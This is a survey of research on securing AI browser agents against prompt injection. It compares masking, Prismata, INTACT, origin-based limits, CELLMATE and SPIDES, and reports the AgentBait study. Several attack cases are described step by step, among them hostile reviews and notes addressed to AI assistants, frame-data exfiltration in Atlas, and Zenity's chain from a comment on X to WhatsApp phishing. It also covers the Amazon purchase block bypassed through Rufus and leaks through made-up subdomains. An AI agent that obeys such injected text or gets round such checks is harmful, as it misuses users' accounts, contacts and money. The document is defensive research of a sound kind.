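In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace untrusted parts of a page with placeholders before the agent sees it. The site's owner adds the attribute `data-untrusted="true"` to each element that may contain text or images from other people, such as a review or a username. A script then hides that content and shows an identifier such as `merchant-name:3` in its place. The agent still sees the site's own menus, buttons and layout, which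 is enough for tasks like sorting products by name.

If the task depends on hidden text, the agent asks a second model about one placeholder and specifies what kind of answer it will accept. The second model can read the text but cannot operate the browser.

| Question about one hidden element | Answers the agent will accept |
|---|---|
| Is the name on this account Michael? | True or false |
| How many stars did the reviewer give? | A whole number from 1 to 5 |
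| What is the tone of this review? | Positive, negative or neutral |

The answer can also be a date or a decimal number, and code rejects any answer of the wrong type. A hostile review can make the second model give a false answer, but that answer cannot contain an instruction to visit a website. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) contrasts masking with plans fixed in advance, like those Foerster and colleagues use. A masked agent can still choose each action after seeing the current page.

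The guarantee covers new instructions but not the truth of the answers, and it requires an honest site with correct labels. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a code repository called `dotfiles`. The repository names are hidden, so the agent asks whether each one is `dotfiles` and stops at the first yes. If the list includes an attacker's repository, one false yes is enough to make the agent invite Marko to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

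Four of the 41 kinds of task that Nikolić and colleagues tested on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, needed free text, such as a contributor's full name. For these, the second model can return text if the user approves it first. With this option, the masked agent completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. Across all their tests, masking raised the typical cost of a task by up to 84%, with the largest increase on the team's own test websites.

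*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approval step when the agent only needs to copy text. Before anything reads the untrusted content, the agent writes a short program for its next action, such as copying a customer's review into a product's "Description" field. The review supplies the text to type but cannot change which field is filled, and the model that chooses actions never sees the review. In tests without attacks, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent. The security argument again assumes that the labels are correct.

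### What one wrong label costs

Nikolić and colleagues tested masking against injections planted in GitLab issues, using 12 attacks from the WASP benchmark. They strengthened the attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. They then repeated the test with one element wrongly labelled as trusted.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17% ± 8 |
| Defensive instructions in the prompt | 8% ± 8 |
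| Masking with correct labels | 0% |
| Masking with one wrong label | 6% ± 5 |

The wrongly labelled element was the issue description, where the attacker had put the injection. A wrong label elsewhere on the page would have made no difference to these attacks. The results for one wrong label and for defensive instructions are too close to rank, given their ranges. Stronger attacks could raise the 6%, since even the unprotected agent resisted most of these attacks, but not the 0%, because there the agent never saw the injection.

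Labels are therefore the weak point if a site's owner does not provide them. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three sites by hand and needed only 15 to 30 rules for each. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer the rules from a page's markup. To keep injections from influencing the labels, they first replaced each piece of text with its length, so a title became something like `[text:length:79]`.

Of the kinds of untrusted element in the hand-written labels, the model missed none on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. The paper reports lower miss rates for Booking.com (5.8%) and GitLab (8.5%) because its totals also include elements that the model wrongly masked. With errors this common, inferred labels reduce the agent's exposure to hostile text but cannot guarantee protection from it.

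### Prismata and the path to a button

Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, also have a model infer who wrote each part of a page, but they let it read some of the text. This creates a problem, because an injection could persuade the labelling model to trust it. Prismata reduces the risk by revealing the page from the outside in. Consider this simplified review section:

```html
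<section aria-label="Customer reviews">
  <div class="review-card">
    <p>[the reviewer's text]</p>
    <button>Reply</button>
  </div>
</section>
```

The labelling model sees the opening `section` element first. The words "Customer reviews" indicate that users wrote what follows, so Prismata gives the whole section a user label without showing the model any review. Other possible labels are the site's developer, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, and an external party such as an advertiser. An inner element can never have a more trusted label than the element around it, so a review cannot be labelled as the developer's text.

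Prismata also checks whether the task needs each button, link and form field. A model decides this from the user's request, the control and the elements that enclose it. If the user asks for a bow tie, a review telling the agent to reset the password does not affect the decision about the account settings button, because the review does not enclose that button. Code then applies the stricter of the two checks' results. It removes untrusted content that the task does not need and lets the agent read, but not click, untrusted content that the task does need.

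An injection can still affect both checks if it lies on the path to a control and nothing earlier on the path indicates untrusted content. Villa and colleagues found this in 94 of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, or about 0.1%. Only 1,086 of the pieces contained anything to click, and among those the rate was 8.7%. Of the 94 cases, 79 involved links, and clicking a link usually does less damage than using a button or form. Language models identified the untrusted content and the signs indicating it, so these counts may contain errors.

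In tests on simulated websites, three kinds of hostile pop-up succeeded 85.5% of the time without Prismata and 0.7% with it. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. On a separate set of 20 tasks, model fees rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and the time spent on model requests rose about two and a half times.

Pop-ups are a favourable test for Prismata because tasks rarely need them and Prismata can remove them. But if the user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, Prismata has to leave the reviews in the agent's view. An injected review could steer the agent towards a worse product or any other action the task permits. Villa and colleagues exclude such attacks from what Prismata protects against. Masking keeps the review's wording away from the agent, although a false answer about the review could still affect the choice.

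### One element at a time

Masking and Prismata both pass the rest of the page to a single model. If a label wrongly lets text through, that text can influence any action still available. Iqbal designed INTACT to keep each element's text out of decisions about other elements.

A page can have thousands of elements, so INTACT divides its markup into chunks of about 1,500 characters. The model picks the chunk where it can best carry out the task, then considers that chunk's elements one by one. The call below is for a search button on the Sam's Club website.

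| Part of the call | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Search Sam's Club for paper towels | User |
| Log | Typed into an input two elements back, in the same form | Harness |
| Form | Inside a form that began two elements back | Harness |
| Element | A button with the `aria-label` "Search" | Page |

The log indicates that someone has probably just typed a search term, but it contains no page text or typed values. The model outputs that the task needs a click. The harness attaches this output to the button in the call, so the model cannot select a different element.

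Two more checks happen outside the model. The harness rejects any action that the element can't perform according to GENTREE's records, such as a click on a heading that isn't part of a link or button. It also asks the user before acting on any element that a third party created or changed.

The calls that choose a chunk are less protected because they read many elements together. Hostile text can lead the planner to the wrong part of the page. These calls cannot propose an action, so the likely result is a failed task. Iqbal treats attacks that only make the agent fail as outside INTACT's scope.

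On the insurance-comparison site from Iqbal's work on authorship, the user asks the agent to open Insurer A's quote. Insurer B's script displays a broker's note with an instruction for AI assistants to open Insurer B's quote instead. A planner that read the whole page in one call followed that instruction. INTACT's planner was given the note only when deciding what to do with the note itself, which had nothing to click. The calls about the two quote links did not include the note's text, and the plan opened only Insurer A's quote.

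The result would be less clear if the broker could add a link. The call about that link would contain the broker's words and could lead to a click. The harness would ask the user first, because Insurer B's script created the link. It would also ask about Insurer A's link for the same reason, since that link comes from Insurer A's script, and the user would have to work out which request to approve. If the comparison site's own script had fetched the quotes, the harness would ask about neither link.

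### A test with a model told to obey

Iqbal tested INTACT's planner on copies of 1,091 real landing pages, each with one added attack. The instructions told the model, gpt-6-luna, to follow injected text even when it conflicted with the user's task. The test therefore measures what an attacker can achieve once the model is persuaded, but gives little evidence of how easily it can be persuaded. For comparison, an ordinary planner used the same model and instructions but received the whole page in one call.

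Half of the attacks were notes with instructions for the agent to click something else on the page, and the other half were form fields with instructions to type in text from elsewhere on the page.

| Attack | Pages | Followed by the ordinary planner | Got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note asking for a click elsewhere | 545 | 404 (74%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Attacker's field in the site's own document | 273 | 216 (79%) | 119 (44%) |
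| Attacker's field in a third-party frame | 273 | 177 (65%) | 13 (5%) |
| All | 1,091 | 797 (73.1%) | 140 (12.8%) |

The last two columns both count hostile steps in a plan, but the ordinary planner's steps would go straight to the browser, while INTACT's would at most produce a request for the user's consent. If the user refused every request, none of INTACT's hostile steps would take effect. In the eight cases with notes, the planner proposed clicking the note, which the harness would reject because a note cannot be clicked. In the other 132 cases, the outcome depends on the user's answer, and a misleading request could lead the user to approve.

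The ordinary planner's 73.1% is probably too low for a persuaded model. Iqbal reran the planner twice on each of 20 of the pages where it had ignored the attack, and it followed the attack at least once on 18 of them.

### Why the attacker's own fields get through

An attack works best against INTACT when the attacker's instruction is in the same element that the attacker wants the agent to use. Isolation keeps a note's text out of the decision about the site's "Buy" button, but a field's text can still affect the decision about that field.

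A button labelled "Continue", which looks like the next step of a form when seen alone, accounted for most of these cases. All 119 plans that used an attacker's element in the site's own document included a click on one, and 101 of them did nothing else with the attacker's elements. Typing into the attacker's field was rare, with 18 cases in the site's document and 13 in frames.

INTACT was much better at protecting the text that the attacker wanted. The ordinary planner copied that text into the attacker's field in 345 of 546 attempts, while INTACT's planner never copied it in full. On the German recipe site lecker.de, INTACT's planner did guess the first word, because the attacker's placeholder quoted most of a sentence from the page and the planner completed it without seeing the rest.

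The payment company's hidden field from Iqbal's checkout example gave the same result. The ordinary planner typed both product names into it, while INTACT's planner had no access to the cart when it considered the field. But every call includes the user's request. If that request contained a card number, a hostile field could get the planner to enter it, and the consent step would be the only protection. Iqbal's attacks targeted text from the page, so the test does not measure this risk.

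Consent requests protect users only if users read them, which is easier when there are few. Without attacks, INTACT would have asked for consent on 112 of the 1,091 tasks. In 58 of these, the third party was a company that manages the site's cookie dialog. Requests would probably be more common at checkouts, since many shops embed another company's payment form. All four steps of the plan in Iqbal's payment example required consent.

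### What isolation costs

Iqbal also compared the two planners on the same tasks without attacks, using a language model to judge whether the elements in each plan could do what the task required.

| | Ordinary planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per task (median) | 1 | 55 |
| Planning time per task (median) | 2.5 seconds | 83.2 seconds |
| Model fees per task (median) | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |
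| Plans judged appropriate | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Plans judged inappropriate | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Plans the judge could not settle | 35.7% | 33.8% |

The fees are small, but few users would want to wait 83 seconds for a plan covering one page. Most of the delay comes from considering elements one after another. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would reduce the median to 12.5 seconds, but has not built this version.

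The paper's main claim is that isolation disrupts 3.7% of tasks. In these 40 of 1,091 tasks, the judge found the ordinary planner's plan appropriate and INTACT's inappropriate. The calculation counts every task with an unsettled verdict as undisrupted. The judge reached a verdict on both plans for only 611 tasks, and 40 is 6.5% of those. In another 46 tasks, the judge found INTACT's plan inappropriate but could not decide whether the ordinary planner's was appropriate.

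Even these figures are indirect, because the same model wrote and judged the plans, and nobody carried them out. Many of the unsettled verdicts depended on what a later page would offer, which only a full run could show.

Isolation also prevents the agent from comparing values across elements. If the user asks for the cheapest flight, each call contains at most one price, and the log does not pass prices to the next call. Masking can handle this task even when the prices are hidden, because the agent can request each one as a number and compare them.

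INTACT's plans also missed 30% of the steps in the ordinary planner's plans, if links to the same address are counted as equivalent. About half of the missing steps were outside the chunk INTACT had chosen. On TravelChinaGuide, for instance, the planner selected only one of two cities because the checkbox for the other was in a different chunk.

### User posts, third-party scripts and changing pages

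The three defences rely on different information about the page, so they fail in different places.

| | Untrusted Content Masking | Prismata | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's post on an honest site | Hides it if the label is correct | Removes it or makes it read-only if the markup indicates a user wrote it | Trusts it as the site's own, but keeps its text out of decisions about other elements |
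| Text that a third-party script adds to the site's document | Hides it only if a label covers it | Restricts it only if the markup gives it away | Attributes it to the third party and asks before acting on it |
| Elements added while the page is open | Masks new elements that have a label | Labels the page again before every action | Records which script added them before the harness captured the page |

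User posts are the clearest gap in INTACT. A text-only post cannot make the agent press another button. But if a post contains a link, GENTREE attributes the link to the site, so the harness would not ask before following it. None of the attacks on the 1,091 pages came from a site's own users, so the 12.8% figure does not cover this case.

Third-party scripts are harder for the other two defences to handle. A shop's owner can label the review section in advance, but may not know what an advertising script will add to the page. Prismata's threat model assumes that hostile scripts stay inside sandboxed frames.

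Pages that change after the harness captures them remain a problem for all three. Prismata restricts the captured copy of the page, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that the live page may differ by the time the agent acts. INTACT plans from one capture, and its planning takes a median of 83 seconds. That leaves far more time for a price to change than the six or seven seconds measured for an ordinary desktop agent. The harness would still need a separate check for changes just before each action.

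A harness could combine the defences by masking the user posts that a site's owner has labelled and using GENTREE's records for content that scripts add. Iqbal suggests that other defences could use information from GENTREE, but used it only with INTACT in the experiments.

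## Limits on reading and acting across sites

Many tasks involve more than one site. Suppose a user has a plumber's invoice open in webmail and asks a browser agent to pay it at the bank. The agent reads an amount and an account number on one origin and types them into a form on another. The same-origin policy would stop a script from doing this, but the agent can do it because the model's input still contains the invoice details when the bank's page opens.

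The user wants this transfer, so a defence has to let the account number through while keeping the rest of the inbox from reaching a stranger. Keeping each site's data on that site would block the transfer.

### What seven browsers let their agents read

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how seven products handle this boundary. In January and February 2026, they opened test pages with frames and tabs from the same and other origins, then asked each agent about the content. Atlas appears twice in the table because it had an ordinary chat mode and an Agent Mode that could operate pages.

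| Agent | Read frames from other origins | Read tabs from other origins | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, chat mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
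| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

To steal data from another origin, an attacker needs an agent that can both read that origin's content and send it somewhere. In the attack on Atlas, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained a frame from a different origin. The page also contained instructions for the agent to include the frame's content in the summary and enter the summary in a form, which then submitted itself to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame taking content from the page around it. The reverse version is more realistic because the attacker needs only an advertising slot, whereas sites with private data usually block other sites from framing them, or load in the frame without the user's login.

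Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same conditions but refused the simple instructions on the test pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to develop stronger attacks, so these refusals are weak evidence that the agents would resist a determined attacker. OpenAI declined the report on Atlas because the report did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged their reports, and the other three vendors had not replied when the paper came out.

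Two agents had further access that would make a successful injection more harmful. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password the user had typed, even though the screen showed only dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript inside frames from other origins, which the researchers demonstrated by changing a frame's background colour.

Saved chats can also carry data between sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed animals that a fictional Alice had mentioned on several pages. A malicious page could exploit this without injecting an instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a phishing page could leave a false bank phone number in the saved chats, and the agent might repeat it weeks later as the bank's own.

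### Four ways data crosses a boundary

The security firm Trail of Bits found related flaws in several products, which it does not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The firm's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat, the servers that run the model, the sites where the user has data, and the rest of the internet. It defines four classes of trust-zone violation by where the data moves.

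| Class | What moves | Example from the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Content from an untrusted source enters the chat | The model reads the invoice, which an outsider wrote |
| CTX_IN | Private data from the user's sites enters the chat | The model also reads the other messages on the screen |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat changes something on the user's sites | The agent enters a payment at the bank |
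| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat leaves in a request to the outside | The agent opens an address that contains text from the inbox |

Paying a legitimate invoice requires INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN, so a harness that blocked all these movements would also block the payment. Attacks do damage by combining them. With INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT, a hostile page can make the agent fetch private data from another site and send it out. In one demonstration of INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN, a page made the agent open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

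CTX_OUT is hard to block completely. Trail of Bits leaked data even when the agent could contact only approved sites, by putting the data in a made-up subdomain of one of them. The computer must look up that name before connecting, so anyone who can observe unencrypted lookups can read the data.

### From a comment on X to a WhatsApp contact list

Zenity's August 2026 demonstration, *Grand Theft Atlas*, shows how a comment on one site can lead an agent to misuse the user's account on another. A user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. An attacker's comment under the post sends the agent to the attacker's website, which presents sending WhatsApp messages as a step in the signup. Atlas opens WhatsApp Web, where the user is logged in, reads the contact list and sends a phishing message to every contact.

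Atlas had several safeguards against this attack, including classifiers for hostile pages and sensitive sites and an instruction to confirm before sending a message. All of them relied on a model to judge whether something looked wrong or whether the user wanted it, and Zenity got past each one. Zenity gives no success rate, so the demonstration does not show how often the attack would work.

In a second attack, the Atlas agent went to Amazon, filled a cart and changed the delivery address, but a limit in the browser's code stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. Zenity tried for days to get past this block and failed. The block covered only that button, however, and the order went through when the agent asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place it.

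Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI replied in February that they showed "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and that it was working on resistance to them. Zenity says there is no patch, because the product is meant to read content and act on it. OpenAI has since retired Atlas and moved its agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the shutdown date. Zenity's tests do not cover the successors.

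### A same-origin policy for agents

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The harness would record the origin of every page and file that enters the chat. If the record is empty, the agent may contact any site. If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that one. If it contains several, the agent may contact none, since nobody can tell which of them influenced the model. For example, an agent that had read an invoice from one site could no longer open a bank's page on another.

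SOPGuard, another recent defence, asks the user to approve transfers between origins instead of forbidding them. Both approaches assume that a transfer is dangerous because it crosses origins. *SPIDES* tests this assumption on cases from MicroNet, a set of 28 linked test websites built for the paper. In one task, the agent had to check a discount on a deals site against the price on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although only a product's name needed to cross origins. In one attack, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile. The email and the profile were on the same origin, so SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the email became public in all 25 runs.

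### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's more selective version dates from December 2025, when Parker, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, introduced Agent Origin Sets. These limit which sites can supply text to the agent and where the agent can act, and they work as follows:

1. For each task session, Chrome keeps one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also act, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*.
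2. The browser can withhold content from every other origin before it reaches the model. TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* quotes Google as saying that this limits leaks between origins.
3. When the agent tries to click or type, the page's origin has to be on the list for acting.
4. Chrome pauses for the user's confirmation before certain steps. Particle News' *Google details layered Chrome safeguards for Gemini's agentic browsing* lists visits to banking and medical sites, sign-ins with the password manager, purchases and messages.

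Chrome also has a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compare proposed actions with the user's goal.

To pay the invoice, webmail could be on the read-only list and the bank on the list for acting. The agent could read the message and enter the payment, but not send email or open an unrelated site. The model would still receive everything visible in the webmail tab, including the subject lines of other messages. The lists also do not restrict which text from the webmail the agent enters in the bank's form.

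The restriction's effectiveness depends largely on who or what decides that an origin belongs to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not tell how Chrome makes this decision, or whether a hostile page could influence it. In their tests, several weeks after Google's announcement, Gemini still read frames from other origins. Chrome may have judged the test frames relevant, or the restriction may not have applied to that version or feature. Even a correct list of relevant origins would let in text that an advertiser's script writes into the webmail page.

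### CELLMATE's rules for requests

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) controls what the agent does on a site as well as which sites it uses. It checks the HTTP requests the browser sends, rather than the agent's clicks, because a request has a fixed meaning for the site's server. Navigation rules are also easy to get around. When the researchers blocked the Browser Use agent from opening Hacker News directly, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

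CELLMATE works in five steps:

1. A site's developers publish an agent sitemap, which matches requests to named actions. On Amazon, for instance, a `POST` request to the checkout's order address is "PlaceOrder".
2. The developers, or another trusted party such as a company's administrator, write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition.
3. A language model reads the user's request, predicts which sites the task needs and selects the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. It sees no web pages, so an injection cannot influence the selection.
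4. The user reviews the selected policies and can change their limits. After that, they stay fixed until the user changes them.
5. A browser extension intercepts every request and allows or blocks it.

A policy that allows a checkout under $50 would also allow two checkouts of $49, so CELLMATE can count requests and permit only one. Amazon's order request does not include the cart total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page's DOM. A hostile script on that page could display a false total and bypass the spending limit. Meng and colleagues assume the attacker controls text such as product reviews, but not the shop's scripts.

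In tests, CELLMATE blocked the WASP benchmark's prompt injections and added 7.25% to 15% to the agent's running time. Current models selected and filled in the policies with over 94% accuracy, which leaves some errors for the user to catch in the review. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because someone must write a sitemap for each site and keep it up to date. The team wrote one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 operations. Where a sitemap is incomplete, CELLMATE adds no protection. A sitemap for Amazon that listed the order address but not conversations with Rufus would probably have missed Zenity's purchase, because the agent's request was only a chat message.

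To pay the invoice, the user has to name both the webmail service and the bank, since CELLMATE rejects requests that don't specify the site. The user also has to set the spending limit, because the model that selects the policies can't read the invoice, which shows that the plumber charged €240. If the user writes "up to €300", the policies could permit reading messages and making one transfer within that amount, while sending email would stay blocked. But CELLMATE does not track where the account number in the transfer came from, so it would allow a transfer to a false one unless the bank offered a policy such as "saved payees only".

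### SPIDES and the controlled reveal

*SPIDES* tracks each piece of data instead. It extends Nikolić and colleagues' masking by giving each element two labels. An integrity label records whether the site's operator can vouch for the content, and a reader label lists the origins that may receive it in addition to the user. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust to set these labels. *SPIDES* treats content from any other site as untrusted and public.

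The harness replaces untrusted or private content with a variable such as `[var_2]`. As in masking, the agent can send the variable to a quarantined model that cannot act, but here the answer becomes another hidden variable. The agent can instead ask to see the value, in which case the harness shows it to the main model but applies the value's labels to the model's entire context. Once the agent reads a stranger's text, for example, its context counts as untrusted for the rest of the task.

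Two conditions decide what the agent may do without asking:

- *P<sub>T</sub>* (trusted action) holds if neither the model's context nor the input to the action contains untrusted data.
- *P<sub>F</sub>* (permitted flow) holds if the target origin is an authorised reader of everything in the context and the input.

| What the agent does | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reads the page | None |
| Clicks, opens a page or submits a form on a trusted site | *P<sub>T</sub>* |
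| Does the same on an untrusted site | *P<sub>T</sub>* or *P<sub>F</sub>* |
| Fills in a field on any site without submitting it | *P<sub>T</sub>* or *P<sub>F</sub>* |
| Runs code in the browser | Always blocked |

If the condition fails, the user has to approve the action. In the invoice task, the webmail operator would probably label the message as untrusted and readable only by the user and the webmail site. Applying the published rules gives this sequence:

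| Step | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the open invoice | A stranger wrote it, and it is private | The model sees `[var_2]` |
| Extract the amount and account number | The quarantined model reads the message | Two more hidden variables |
| Open the bank's site | The address comes from the user's request | Allowed |
| Put the hidden values in the payment form | They are untrusted, and the bank is not an authorised reader | The user decides |
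| Click "Pay" | The model has still read nothing untrusted | Allowed |

The user's decision about the account number is therefore the only check before the money is sent. If the agent had revealed the invoice to the main model, that model's context would be untrusted and private. The agent would then need approval to open the bank's site, to fill in the form and to click "Pay".

SPIDES gives four guarantees, which hold whatever model drives the agent:

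- **Isolation.** Until a reveal, the main model's context contains no attacker-controlled or restricted content.
- **Integrity.** Without the user's approval, actions that use the user's accounts depend only on trusted data.
- **Confidentiality.** Data goes beyond its authorised readers only if no untrusted content influenced the transfer or the user approved it.
- **Quarantine containment.** The quarantined model's output can go only to another quarantined call, to the main model through a reveal, or to the user.

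All four depend on correct labels and on the user's list of trusted sites. The confidentiality guarantee also deliberately allows private data to go to any site when *P<sub>T</sub>* holds, because no attacker influenced the agent's decision in that case. SPIDES would therefore not stop an agent from typing the user's address into the wrong form by mistake.

### What SPIDES cost on MicroNet

MicroNet has 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between origins. The attacks come from hostile websites, users' posts and third-party frames. Whenever an injected instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's answer with the actions the attacker wanted.

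Across five models, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against SPIDES, 4.6% to 6.8% against Untrusted Content Masking and 53.2% to 73.2% against SOPGuard. SOPGuard did badly partly because it checks only transfers between origins, while half of the attacks were meant to trigger unwanted actions. Masking stopped every injected instruction but failed in 43% to 63% of runs where the attacker supplied false data, such as a wrong value that the agent needed for its next step. Only six of the 56 attacks were of this kind. SPIDES stops these attacks by asking the user. The simulated user always refused requests that an attacker had influenced, but a real user would sometimes approve one.

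The completion rates below combine the paper's separate results for tasks that do and don't depend on hidden data.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

SPIDES lowered the first three models' scores by 5 to 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 scored higher with it because the provider's safety filters blocked some tasks when the model's input included login details or phishing messages, and masking hid these. Estimated model fees roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42. The user had to approve an average of 1.84 actions per completed task, compared with 0.22 under SOPGuard.

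### Three attacks on the invoice task

The differences between the defences are easiest to see if the invoice is hostile. It might contain an instruction to send the inbox to an unrelated website or to forward it by email. Or it might contain no instruction, only the attacker's account number in place of the plumber's.

| Defence | Sends the inbox to another website | Forwards the inbox by email | Gives a false account number |
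|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' rule | Blocked | Allowed, because webmail is the one permitted origin | No payment is possible |
| Agent Origin Sets | Blocked unless Chrome adds the website to the task | Blocked while webmail is read-only | Passes if the user confirms the payment |
| CELLMATE | Blocked | Blocked unless the user approved sending email | Passes if the amount is within the limit |
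| SPIDES | The model does not see the instruction; after a reveal, the user decides | The same | The user decides before the number enters the form |

The false account number is the hardest to stop because a genuine one would also pass from the invoice to the bank's form. The defences also differ in when they involve the user. With CELLMATE, the user approves the policies before the agent opens the invoice, so the approval dialog cannot show the account number. SPIDES prompts the user when the number is about to enter the bank's form, and Chrome would presumably prompt them before the payment. By then the user can compare the number with an earlier invoice or a saved payee, if they have one.

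## Checking the page and the action against the user's request

The false account number in the plumber's invoice would pass every check on the page itself. The webmail site displays the message accurately, the number stays the same until the agent copies it, and the site's records show which account sent it. The payment is wrong only because the bank account isn't the plumber's. To discover that, the agent has to compare the page with something outside it, such as a fact the user already knows or the wording of the request.

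### Two kinds of consistency

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) turn these comparisons into two variables. They divide a task into four parts. The user's side supplies background facts and a goal. The page supplies an inducement, such as a prize or a security warning, and an objective, the action the attacker wants.

Environment consistency, *α*, compares the inducement with the background:

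- *α* = 0 if the two conflict.
- *α* = 1 if they do not conflict. This includes claims that the agent has no way to verify.

Intention consistency, *γ*, compares the attacker's objective with the user's goal:

- *γ* = −1 if the objective conflicts with the goal.
- *γ* = 0 if it seems to fit but goes further than the user asked.
- *γ* = +1 if it matches the goal.

Suppose the user asks an agent to complete a customer survey, and the page offers a prize draw with a field for a bank card number. Entering the card number goes beyond the user's request, so *γ* = 0. The value of *α* depends on what the agent knows about the survey.

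Suppose the user asks the agent to send a CV to a company's HR department, and the page gives the address as `hrs@company.com`. Sending the CV to HR is what the user wanted, so *γ* = +1. If the background gives the real address, `hr@company.com`, then *α* = 0.

| What the page wants | What the user's side contains | *α* | *γ* | Counts as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A card number for the prize draw | No facts about the survey | 1 | 0 | Yes |
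| The same | "This survey needs no card details" | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The same | An instruction not to share financial details | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| A CV sent to `hrs@company.com` | "HR's address is `hr@company.com`" | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| The same | No address | 1 | +1 | No |

Wu and colleagues call an attack AgentBait if the agent carries out the attacker's objective while *α* = 0 or *γ* ≤ 0. This definition covers five of the six combinations. They exclude the sixth, where *α* ≠ 0 and *γ* > 0, because any remaining risk comes from the task itself.

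The last row shows a gap in this reasoning, because the address is as false as in the row above but the agent has nothing to compare it with. Guardio's fake Walmart shop falls into one row or the other depending on whether the agent knows Walmart's real address. *α* records only conflicts with what the agent knows, so a false page can score 1.

### The AgentBait test

Wu and colleagues tested five open-source frameworks with their default settings and GPT-4o. They combined five inducements (a trusted identity, urgency, social proof, a reward, and an extra step that blends into the task) with four objectives (granting permissions, downloading a file, giving out personal details, and giving out sensitive ones such as card numbers). They wrote each of the 20 combinations in all five attack patterns and placed them in five settings, such as shopping and job applications, for a total of 500 tasks.

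The researchers varied *α* and *γ* by changing the facts and goals in the prompt rather than the attack on the page. An attack counted as successful if the agent's action log contained the attacker's objective, such as typing the test card number. On average, 67.5% of attacks succeeded.

| | *γ* = −1 | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0 | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| *α* = 1 | 55.4% | 75.2% | Excluded by definition |

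Attacks succeeded 19 to 20 percentage points less often when the attacker's objective conflicted with the user's goal than when it only went beyond the request. Even with a direct conflict, more than half of the attacks succeeded. A fact in the prompt that contradicted the page lowered success by only two or three points, so the agents mostly failed to use information that showed the page was false.

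General warnings in the frameworks' own prompts did not help much either. SeeAct's prompt allows its model to stop when a step is potentially dangerous, but its average of 65.6% was close to Browser Use's 66.6%.

The agents were most careful with sensitive details, where 56.4% of attacks succeeded, and least careful with permissions such as camera access, where 80.9% did. They refused in 597 of the 824 failed attacks, so they refused in about a quarter of all runs. In the other 227 failed attacks, the agent ran out of time or could not operate the page.

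Because these pages were simplified, the team also added pop-ups to copies of 26 real websites, using the inducements and objectives that had worked best. The success rate was 12.4% lower on these copies, but still above 70% excluding runs where the agent had technical trouble with the page.

### Extra steps that sound like part of the task

One experiment isolates the effect of wording. The user asked the agent to register for course A, and the researchers added a step at the end of the registration form. They varied how the page introduced that step.

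| How the page introduces the extra step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| As part of registering for course A | 78.4% |
| As optional | 65.0% |
| With no added wording (control) | 55.0% |
| As part of registering for course B | 48.4% |

The percentages for individual frameworks are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests 12 runs each and about 60 per row. That sample is large enough to take the rise from 55.0% to 78.4% seriously, but not the drop to 48.4%. In their logs, the agents often repeated the page's wording as their reason for continuing. But the control result is also high, so agents will often fill in a field at the end of a form with little persuasion.

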